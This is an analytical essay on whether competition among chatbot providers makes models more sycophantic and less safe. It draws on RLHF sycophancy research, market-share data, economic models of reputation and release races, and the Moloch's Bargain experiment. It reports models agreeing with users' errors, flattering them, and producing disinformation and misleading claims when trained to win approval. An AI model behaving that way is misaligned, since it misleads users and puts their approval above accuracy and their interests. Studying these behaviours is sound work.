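# Does competition among many AI providers make chatbots more sycophantic and less safe?

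## The chatbot market and what is being asked

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions, writes text and holds conversations. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. OpenAI opened the mass market with ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and smaller services now compete with it.

Critics complain that chatbots flatter people by telling them that a wrong answer is right or a weak essay is strong, which researchers call sycophancy. They also complain that the firms behind chatbots take too little care over the harm they can do. A provider is any firm that trains a model or offers one to users, and many providers offer models they did not train. It is not obvious whether competition among providers makes either fault better or worse. A market of many small providers might produce more flattery and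 weaker safety practice than a market held by a few large firms. Small providers might also push harder for engagement, meaning the provider's own measure of how often and how long people use a product.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than accuracy or the user's interest warrants. The simplest case is agreeing with an error. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. A model can also start with the right answer, then switch to a wrong one when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Another form is unearned praise, such as adding "You are fantastic" to a reply regardless of what the user wrote. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement and praise as separate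 behaviors, so training a model to stop praising users may well not stop it from agreeing with their errors.

Much agreement is harmless, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction or qualification. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the answer is worse as a result. Dropped answers are harder to classify, because the model may have been uncertain to begin with. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) aims to measure that possibility. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, which may help explain why benchmarks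 disagree. They found no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### How training on ratings can produce it

Sycophancy comes partly from how providers train a model after its initial training on text. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The provider trains a second model, the reward model, to give high scores to the kind of answer people pick, then adjusts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model scores those answers higher and the chatbot learns to produce them. An influential study by Sharma and colleagues, which *PARROT* (2025) summarizes, found sycophancy across the major assistants and linked it to reward models that gave higher scores to answers matching users' beliefs.

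*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training increases sycophancy. In its idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them.

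Under this rule, a slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Suppose that before this stage a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers get the same score, and all correcting answers share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model then agrees with the mistake 27% of the time if β is 1, and about 65% of the time if β is 5.

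Real reward models sometimes favor agreement over correctness. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had signaled a wrong belief or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring answer from a larger and larger pool made the output more sycophantic on those prompts, but less sycophantic on the others, which were the majority.

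The people who rate the answers also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of human preferences and measured how much more often people preferred the more validating of two answers to the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

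But the collections differed sharply for mistaken claims about moral and personal matters. The gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers to rank models, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. If they are right, a provider that trains on its own users' votes is using the riskier kind of rating. OpenAI trained on such votes before it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

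Ratings are one source of sycophancy, and information about the user in the prompt is another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining. Providers also compete on memory and personalization, so user information may come to contribute as much to sycophancy as ratings do.

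### Safety behavior, and who bears the harm

Safety behavior means how a model handles risky situations, such as a user who mentions suicide or asks how to make a poison. It also covers how carefully the provider tests, delays or restricts the model. Competition may affect safety behavior quite differently than it affects flattery, because the two kinds of failure harm different people.

The user a chatbot flatters is also a customer, who can leave if they find the flattery grating or trace a bad decision back to it. Economists use the term "reputational stake" for the future profit a firm loses if customers find out that its quality is poor. A firm with a large stake has reason to avoid that outcome.

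Competition does less to correct bad advice when users have trouble finding out that it was bad. Advice is often a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality well even after using it. Someone who is told that a business plan is sound, and then watches the business fail, may blame the economy, because the praise felt good at the time and nothing afterward identifies it as the cause.

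Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. A swindler who gets a chatbot to write persuasive letters has no reason to leave the provider, and the people who lose money to those letters are not customers who could leave. Having more providers does not protect them, and it lets the swindler try another one after a refusal. Consumer choice therefore does little to restrain the firm, though law, public reputation or the provider's own scruples still can.

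The division is not exact. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user harms its own customer, and one that takes the user's side in a family quarrel may harm a relative who never sees the conversation. Even so, evidence that competition reduces flattery would not by itself show that it reduces harm to outsiders, or vice versa.

### What "more competition" means

People who argue about competition among chatbots often fail to distinguish the number of firms, the size of a given firm and the intensity of rivalry, meaning how readily customers switch between firms. Two firms whose customers switch freely may compete harder than twenty whose customers stay put. Google is second in chatbots but can pay for Gemini out of a very profitable search business, and it would still be a large firm if ten new competitors arrived. The claim that firms cut corners to keep customers is about rivalry, while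 the claim that only big firms can afford proper safety teams is about size. The number of firms matters mainly because having more of them makes it more likely that at least one is careless.

The evidence on rivalry is mixed. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), by the mobile app tracking firm Apptopia, reports that 86% of US users regularly used just one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026 (opening it at least five times in a month). In three of the four app pairings Apptopia studied, people who downloaded a rival app then spent more time in their old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

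That looks like loyalty or habit, but Apptopia's September edition also reports that Claude's share of US daily app users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, before slipping to 14.4% in August. Shares would not move that fast if customers were stuck.

It is also unclear how much of this is business stealing, meaning customers taken from rivals rather than new to the market. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of estimates from the web-analytics firm Similarweb, suggests there is less of it than the headlines imply. Between October 2025 and October 2026, ChatGPT's monthly web visits barely changed, from 6.17 billion to 6.05 billion, while visits to the seven largest assistants together rose from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion. Most of the rivals' gain therefore did not come from ChatGPT's existing traffic, though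 ChatGPT might have captured some of that growth if Gemini and Claude had not existed.

Providers also operate at different layers, and the number of firms differs greatly from one to the next:

- **Frontier training.** A small group of companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, train the most capable models of the day.
- **Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. The Chinese firm DeepSeek does this with its V4 Pro.
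- **Apps on others' models.** Perplexity, a search assistant, sends its users' questions to third-party models, and Microsoft's Copilot draws on OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own.

Many small firms can enter the app layer while frontier training hardly changes. A thousand companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented friend or partner, could all run on four or five models. Each app would inherit its model's tendencies and add its own instructions and way of making money. An app's maker could also use an altered open-weight model with the original developer's safeguards removed.

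This long tail already exists. Voronoi's *AI Chatbot Visits Doubled in a Year* describes a study of more than 10,500 AI tools, in which ten chatbots received 58.8% of all visits between August 2024 and July 2025. The remaining 41% went to the other tools, many of which are not chatbots.

### How concentrated the market is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the usual measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

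The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) gives Similarweb's estimates of each chatbot's share of website visits around May 2025: ChatGPT 77.6%, Gemini 7.3%, DeepSeek 6%, Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI) 3% and Claude 1.4%. Adding the squares of these shares gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of roughly 6,100, equivalent to a market of 1.6 equal-sized firms.

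In October 2026, according to Momentic, ChatGPT had 56.6% of the chatbot market, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, with four others sharing the remaining 7%. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 3,970, which is as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.5 firms. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The chatbot market's HHI has fallen a long way but is still more than twice that level.

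The Decoder and Momentic do not report on quite the same set of services. Momentic's own figures for both dates, which cover the same seven assistants throughout, show a slightly larger fall:

| Share of web visits (%) | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Gemini | 7.6 | 14.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 24.7 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
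| DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| HHI (calculated from the shares) | 6,350 | 5,580 | 4,740 | 3,840 | 3,970 |
| Equal-sized firms | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The bottom group, which matters most for a question about small providers, lost almost half its combined share while the market as a whole became less concentrated. Google and Anthropic gained nearly all of the share that ChatGPT and the smaller services lost. The decline in the HHI has stalled since the spring of 2026.

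Similarweb's own publications roughly agree. *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share falling from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, when Gemini had 27 to 28% and Claude close to 9%. The fuller series in PPC Land (2026), which includes an "other" category, implies that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from about 5,960 to 3,630.

Web visits are only a partial measure, however, and using a different one changes the answer considerably. Graphite, a marketing agency that acknowledges its financial interest in AI looking large, estimates in *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* that 83% of chatbot sessions worldwide take place in mobile apps. It put ChatGPT's share at 89% of sessions across five products at the end of 2025. By September 2026 the estimate was just over 81% across six products, and no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes'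 *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's share alone puts the HHI for sessions above 6,500, about the same as the HHI for web visits in May 2025.

Counts of people give much lower figures, partly because ChatGPT's users come back more often than its rivals' users. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that at the end of May 2026 ChatGPT had 46%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% and the rest under 5% each, according to the American Bazaar, for an HHI of about 3,000. Among daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Fortune (2026), and to 38.1% in April 2026, according to Apptopia. With Gemini at about 25% and Claude at 13.1%, these three alone contribute about 2,250 points to the HHI.

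Momentic's web figures leave out companion apps such as Character.AI, the big Chinese assistants such as Doubao, and Meta AI, which is mostly used inside Meta's other apps. Yet by August 2026 Meta AI had the second-largest chatbot app in the United States, with 17.7% of daily users by Apptopia's count.

Business use is also absent. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, attributes about 45% of Anthropic's revenue to its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. The omission of companion apps is a particular problem because their product is a relationship with the user, so the companies that make them are presumably more tempted to use flattery than companies that make coding tools.

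The estimates of concentration range from a little over 2,200 to more than 6,500. All of them are above the guideline threshold, though concentration has fallen in every series that has an earlier figure. The market is not fragmented, although the trade press sometimes calls it that. A fragmented market is divided among many providers, none with a large share. A market of twenty equal firms, for example, would score 500.

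Since 2025, one dominant firm has come to face two strong, well-funded challengers. That experience can show how a leader behaves when rivals gain on it, but not directly how twenty small frontier developers would behave. No such market has existed, so claims about one are partly extrapolation from small app makers, open-weight models and other industries.

There are four views on how more competition would affect chatbots. The first is that it makes them worse, because providers afraid of losing users will flatter them and rush releases. The second is that it makes providers behave better, because users who can leave will abandon products that mislead or endanger them. The third is that large, profitable firms behave better because they have more to lose from a scandal and more money to spend on preventing one. The fourth is that the number of firms matters less than how they earn their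 revenue and what the law requires of them.

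## The case that more rivals mean more flattery and less caution

One of the 272 experts questioned for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called competitive dynamics a major factor in chatbots telling users what they want to hear. That is a single anonymous opinion, but economic theory offers several reasons it could be right.

### Reputation and firm size

A firm that secretly lowers its quality profits now but risks losing customers later. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) showed that a firm will keep its quality up only if the future profit it would lose by cheating, discounted to today's value, exceeds the one-time gain. They assumed that buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, that no court enforces the firm's promises and that its managers care only about money.

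Fierce price competition can remove that future profit by pushing the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing extra next year, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler show that a firm in this position always cheats, even if every buyer learns of it immediately afterward. Buyers come to expect this and refuse to pay for promised quality, so they get the minimum quality.

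A firm may still behave well if it has sunk money into assets it cannot resell, because it needs loyal customers to earn that money back. This could matter for chatbots, because a company that has trained its own frontier model has sunk far more money than the maker of a small app that runs on someone else's model.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied how far above cost the price has to be. An earlier working paper, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the formula:

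price = c + r(c − c₀)

Here c is the cost of a good product, c₀ is the cost of the worst product the firm could pass off as good, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out. If a good product costs $10, a bad one costs $6 and r is 5%, the price has to be $10.20. The premium needed to keep the firm honest is much larger when buyers are bad at detecting poor quality. If they notice it only one time in five, the premium rises from 20 cents to $1.

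Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to judge even after purchase, and flattery may be another. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that developers had trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as validating incorrect beliefs. They still did about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a customer comparing benchmark scores would have missed the difference.

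Both theories describe markets with many sellers, in which good quality survives as long as the price stays high enough, so neither implies that a market needs to have few firms. Klein and Leffler mention one advantage of size in a footnote. A large firm's customers are more likely to have friends and family who also buy from it, so word of bad quality reaches its other customers sooner.

To link reputation to firm size, the argument needs an assumption about where the gain from flattery comes from. Suppose it comes from winning rivals' customers. The example below is invented, with numbers chosen for convenience, and does not come from Klein and Leffler or from Shapiro.

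A firm with market share s can flatter users to draw them away from rivals. Its one-time gain is k(1 − s), because 1 − s is the part of the market it does not yet have. With probability p, users find out and leave. The firm then loses future profit worth m·s·d/(1 − d), where m·s is its profit per period and d is the value today of a dollar earned one period later. It stays honest only if

k(1 − s) ≤ p·m·s·d/(1 − d)

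If k and m are both 1, p is 0.2 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.8s. The firm then stays honest only if 1 − s ≤ 1.8s, which requires a share of at least about 36%.

| Market share | Gain from flattery | Expected loss | Chance of discovery needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.09 | Even 100% is too low |

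The strongest form of the claim that dividing a market among more firms leads to more flattery is that two equal firms would both be honest, but twenty equal firms would all flatter their users, even if users were certain to find out.

The result depends entirely on the assumption about the gain. If flattery instead keeps a firm's existing users around for longer, the gain is k·s. The share s then cancels from both sides and the condition becomes k ≤ 1.8, so a firm with 5% of the market is as honest as one with 50%.

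The logit model, a standard model of how consumers choose among brands, gives a middle case. In it, making a product slightly more appealing wins customers in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is the firm's market share. A tiny firm gains little because few people consider it, and a giant gains little because it already has most of the customers. Firms of every size stay honest when k is 1, and only those with less than 10% of the market flatter when k is 2. Small firms are still more easily tempted to flatter, but the effect is much weaker than in the table.

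The middle case seems the most realistic for chatbots, since an unknown app is unlikely to win as many of ChatGPT's users as Google could. Flattery probably also has much of its effect on existing users, because people who have never tried the product don't hear it. The reputation argument therefore gives only modest reason to expect more flattery from small providers.

### Giving people what they already believe

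*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) studies a newspaper market in which readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, although they also dislike slanted reporting to some extent. Newspapers choose how far to slant their stories, and then set prices.

If all readers share the same bias, competition doesn't make newspapers more accurate. Two competing newspapers slant toward the shared belief as much as a single newspaper would, but they charge less.

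Competition can make news slant worse when readers disagree with each other. A single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone stays near the middle, because a story that pleases one side annoys the other. Two newspapers divide the readers between them and slant in opposite directions. Being different also protects them from a price war, so they can end up with positions more extreme than those of any of their readers. Mullainathan and Shleifer also find, however, that someone who reads both papers can offset one slant against the other.

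A monopoly newspaper moderates its slant because it prints one edition for everybody, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer. A monopoly chatbot with memory and personalization could agree with both left-wing and right-wing users, so slanted answers would not depend on rivals splitting the audience. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile increases inappropriate agreement, which suggests that models already tend to do this.

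A second newspaper gives a reader a different slant, but because chatbots personalize their answers, a second flattering chatbot may just repeat the user's own opinion. Most US users regularly use only one chatbot app anyway, according to Apptopia.

For chatbots, then, the news model better supports the claim that competition fails to cure flattery than the claim that competition causes it. Most users presumably like praise, so flattery is closer to the case in which one firm and two firms slant equally. This assumes that users reward flattery, which is an empirical question.

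A company may not profit from exposing a rival chatbot's flattery. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why. A shrouded attribute is a product feature that some buyers overlook, such as the price of ink when they buy a printer. Competition drives printer prices very low, and the firms make their money on ink.

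If an honest firm advertises the trick, buyers who understand it can get the cheap printer from a rival and print less. The honest firm has paid to educate them without gaining a customer, so no firm discloses the trick.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. A user who learns that an assistant flatters people can stay with it and tell it to be blunt, in which case the firm that issued the warning gains nothing. The parallel is loose, however, because flattery is not a separately priced add-on and the instruction may not work. A provider known for candor might well keep the customers it educates.

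### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains language models to beat a competitor. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for office and posting about the news.

For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the preferred ones. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked messages from before and after training for false or harmful content. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

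The most quotable result is that 7.5% more engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both numbers describe Qwen after the second version of the training, and both sound larger than they are. The 7.5% means that the simulated audience preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's about 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, but from a low base, rising from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the audience also preferred its posts after training.

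The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after the second version of the training. The last two columns average the relative change over both models and both versions. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, income and similar traits instead of life stories.

| Behavior | Qwen | Llama | Average change, main audience | Average change, second audience |
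|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

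Misbehavior usually increased with the main audience. With the second audience, only misleading sales claims and populism rose clearly. Populism is the least obvious misbehavior on the list, and El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

It is also unclear how closely the misbehavior is tied to winning. In the first version of the sales training, Qwen's misleading claims rose by 57%, but its success with the audience hardly changed. If misleading claims helped win sales, sales should have risen more.

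Simulated audiences are a further weakness, because they cannot check a claim against what they know of the world and penalize a model for making it up. El and Zou ran one test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated customers. The test shows that training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, but it covered only one model and one task and did not test whether humans reward the false claims specifically.

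El and Zou never varied the number of competitors, which is the main limitation for a question about market structure. There were always two messages, and during training the same model wrote both. A monopolist that trained its chatbot on its own users' preferences could get the same result. The experiment tests the effect of training hard for an audience's approval, which is fairly closely related to sycophancy.

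Competition would add to the problem if it led providers to train harder for approval. That is plausible, and it could matter a lot, because in Shapira and colleagues' account stronger training greatly magnifies a slight preference among raters for agreement. But El and Zou chose the strength of the training themselves, so their results cannot show whether rivals would push a provider to train harder.

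### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

The safety argument starts from harm to people other than the customer, which Bengio and colleagues call a typical market failure. They add that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel, so their view carries some weight. But they claim only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages." Their argument includes no figures for how much testing firms have skipped because of rivals. They also found only limited evidence on whether the safety measures that leading developers have adopted voluntarily work in the long term. Their conclusion is best read as a considered judgment about incentives rather than a measurement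 of what competition has done.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses a two-period mathematical model to set out the incentives. In the simplest case, a single firm has a new AI product and does not know whether it is safe. The firm can release the product in the first period or hold it back and test it privately.

A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period on the market and gives consumers an additional benefit of C. An unsafe product causes harm of D to society in the period of its release. The firm pays L of that harm in liability and then withdraws the product. Testing catches an unsafe product with some probability and never flags a safe one.

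The firm's choice matches what is best for society when

(D − L)/L = C/1

The ratio of the harm the firm does not pay for to the harm it does pay for has to equal the ratio of consumer benefit to the firm's profit. This means setting liability at L = D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is consumer benefit divided by profit. Suppose consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, and an unsafe product does harm of 40. The right liability is then 40/4, or 10. The firm does not pay for 30 of the harm and pays for 10, a ratio of 3, equal to C.

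The effect of setting liability too low or too high is clearest in a single period without testing. The firm releases its product if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + L), where L is the firm's liability. If L is 10, the cutoff is about 9%, which is also the best cutoff for society. If L is 2, the firm accepts a risk of up to 33%. If L is 40, the full harm, the firm accepts a risk of only up to 2.4%, which is too cautious, because it bears all of the harm but receives only a quarter of the benefit.

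Now suppose there are two such firms, liability is at the correct level of 10, and each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that testing is perfect, so waiting one period removes all the risk. Society would do best if both firms waited, and so would the two firms taken together.

But a firm that releases alone gets a head start, and Choi and colleagues assume that it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives. Putting a share of 70% into their formulas, along with a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the two products' risks and equal weight on both periods, gives these expected profits for one of the firms:

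| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Firm releases early | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early, and each earns 0.42 when it could have earned 0.47. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Correctly set liability does not prevent it, because liability aligns the firms' interests with society's but does not resolve the conflict between the firms.

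The outcome depends on the size of the head start. With these numbers, both firms will release early if the pioneer would keep more than about 62% of the market, and both will wait if it would keep less than about 56%. Between those shares, each firm prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do, so both may wait or both may rush. Choi and colleagues attribute a rush in this range to the fear of missing out.

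Correlated risks also make a race more likely. If one product being safe makes the other more likely to be safe, the two firms are more likely to share the market, which is when a head start is worth having. The effect is tiny in this example, where going from no correlation to perfect correlation lowers the share at which a race becomes certain from 62% to 61%.

Competition can also slow releases when risks are highly correlated and private testing is unreliable, because a firm can then learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's.

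Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance of an unsafe product is 15%, testing catches 70% of unsafe products, and the pioneer would keep only 55% of the market. Liability stays at 10. If both firms release early, each expects to earn 0.10, and if both wait, each expects 0.04. But if only one releases early, the firm that waits expects to earn 0.38 and the pioneer expects to lose 0.18. So neither firm goes first, although both would be better off if they released early together. With the same consumer benefit and harm as before, society would also be better off if they did.

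Choi and colleagues calculate that the danger of a race is greatest when the risk is moderate and the head start is large. As the risk rises, firms wait too long instead of racing. At very high risk, no firm releases early, whether or not it has a competitor.

The model applies to chatbots only in part. It covers when firms release a product but not how much they spend on making it safe, which Choi and colleagues leave for future work. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. OpenAI can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Yet one of the policies that Choi and colleagues suggest is public support for open-weight models, to shrink the leader's head start.

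More importantly, they compare two competing firms with the same two firms acting together, not two firms with twenty. Adding firms could plausibly make a race more or less likely. One impatient firm is enough to start a race, and a group of twenty is more likely than a pair to include one. But each of the twenty also has more rivals to learn from if it waits, and a pioneer that expects nineteen imitators may not keep much of a head start. The model gives a sound reason to worry about rivalry between leading developers, but much less reason to prefer a market of three firms to one of ten.

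### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people cut corners when they have a competitor. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played a game in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Every unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

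Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict how they played, but it did not.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their opponent's choices. In a level race, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. This was the study's most robust result, and it fits the idea that one careless competitor can make others careless.

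The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

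Because these patterns come from an exploratory analysis, another experiment would need to confirm them. In the game, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI company can pass much of the harm on to outsiders, so real firms may have more reason to be reckless than the participants did. Each participant also faced only one opponent, so the experiment doesn't show whether more rivals would have made them less careful.

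## The case that more rivals keep providers honest

The case for competition is that a monopolist has the most freedom to flatter, because users can punish a chatbot provider for flattery only if they can switch to another. Rivals also have a reason to expose each other's faults, and one of them may try to win customers by being candid.

### When users can leave

The reputation condition in the previous section makes a monopolist look better than it should, for two reasons. It uses the same p, the probability that users find out about flattery and leave, for every firm, but a monopolist's users may find out and stay anyway. It also counts only the customers that flattery wins from rivals, but a monopolist can still profit from flattery if people who enjoy praise use the chatbot more.

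If e stands for the gain from heavier use by existing users, a firm with market share s stays honest only if

k(1 − s) + e·s ≤ p·m·s·d/(1 − d)

Now p rises with the number of alternatives. The other symbols mean the same as before, and k still measures how many customers flattery wins from rivals. The numbers below are again invented.

Suppose k is 0.2, e is 0.5, m is 1 and d is 0.9. A monopolist that flatters gains 0.50 from heavier use, but it has no rivals to take customers from. If the chance that users leave is 5%, its expected loss is 0.45, so it flatters. With five equal firms and a 20% chance that users leave, each firm gains 0.26 from flattery and has an expected loss of 0.36, so all five stay honest. But if k is 1, each firm gains 0.90 and its expected loss is still 0.36, so all five flatter.

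Competition can therefore push either way, depending on how many users flattery wins and how readily users leave. With N equal firms and these values of m and d, the condition simplifies to

p ≥ (e + k(N − 1))/9

Each additional rival has to raise the chance of users leaving by k/9 just to keep the firms honest. That is about 2 percentage points when k is 0.2 and 11 points when k is 1.

| Equal firms | Chance of users leaving needed for honesty, k = 0.2 | Same, k = 1 |
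|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 14% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | Even 100% is too low |
| 20 | 48% | Even 100% is too low |

The first rival probably raises p the most, because it makes leaving possible. A twentieth rival adds little to what the other nineteen offer. So this version of the argument supports a market with several strong rivals over a very fragmented one.

Small firms need a lower chance of users leaving to stay honest if flattery wins fewer customers for a firm that few people consider, which is the more realistic assumption according to the previous section. The gain from rivals' customers is then k·s(1 − s), and the condition becomes p ≥ (e + k(1 − s))/9. Even when k is 1, the required chance of leaving is never more than 17%, however small the firm, so rivals only have to make users moderately more willing to leave.

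The argument is strongest if enough users prefer candor that flattery drives more customers to rivals than it attracts, which makes k negative. With k at −0.2, each of five equal firms would lose by flattering even if p were zero. A monopolist would still flatter, since it has no rivals to lose customers to.

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, gives a reason customers might leave more readily when firms compete. In Hörner's model, effort makes good quality more likely but does not guarantee it, and some firms never make the effort. Customers who have had many good results from a firm become almost certain that it is not one of those firms. If they have no alternative, they attribute a bad result to luck, so the firm can reduce its effort once its reputation is secure. If rivals have equally good records, a disappointed customer loses little by switching, so the firm has to keep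 making the effort.

Competition can keep providers honest only if customers notice bad results at least some of the time. More alternatives make it easier for customers to leave, but do not by themselves help them detect flattery.

### When rivals reveal the truth

Rivals could also help users detect bad answers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) studied this effect in the news business in *Media Bias and Reputation*. Unlike the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, the readers in this one want accurate news but cannot check most of it. They therefore judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe, which gives a newspaper that wants to look accurate a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that this can happen without biased reporters or political pressure.

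The same could happen with a chatbot. In an invented example, a user who is 70% sure that two medicines are safe to take together asks a chatbot about them. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be excellent, which means always right, or ordinary, which means right 75% of the time. It is in fact ordinary, and its analysis points to "unsafe." If her 70% was a reasonable starting estimate, there is now a 56% chance that the combination is unsafe.

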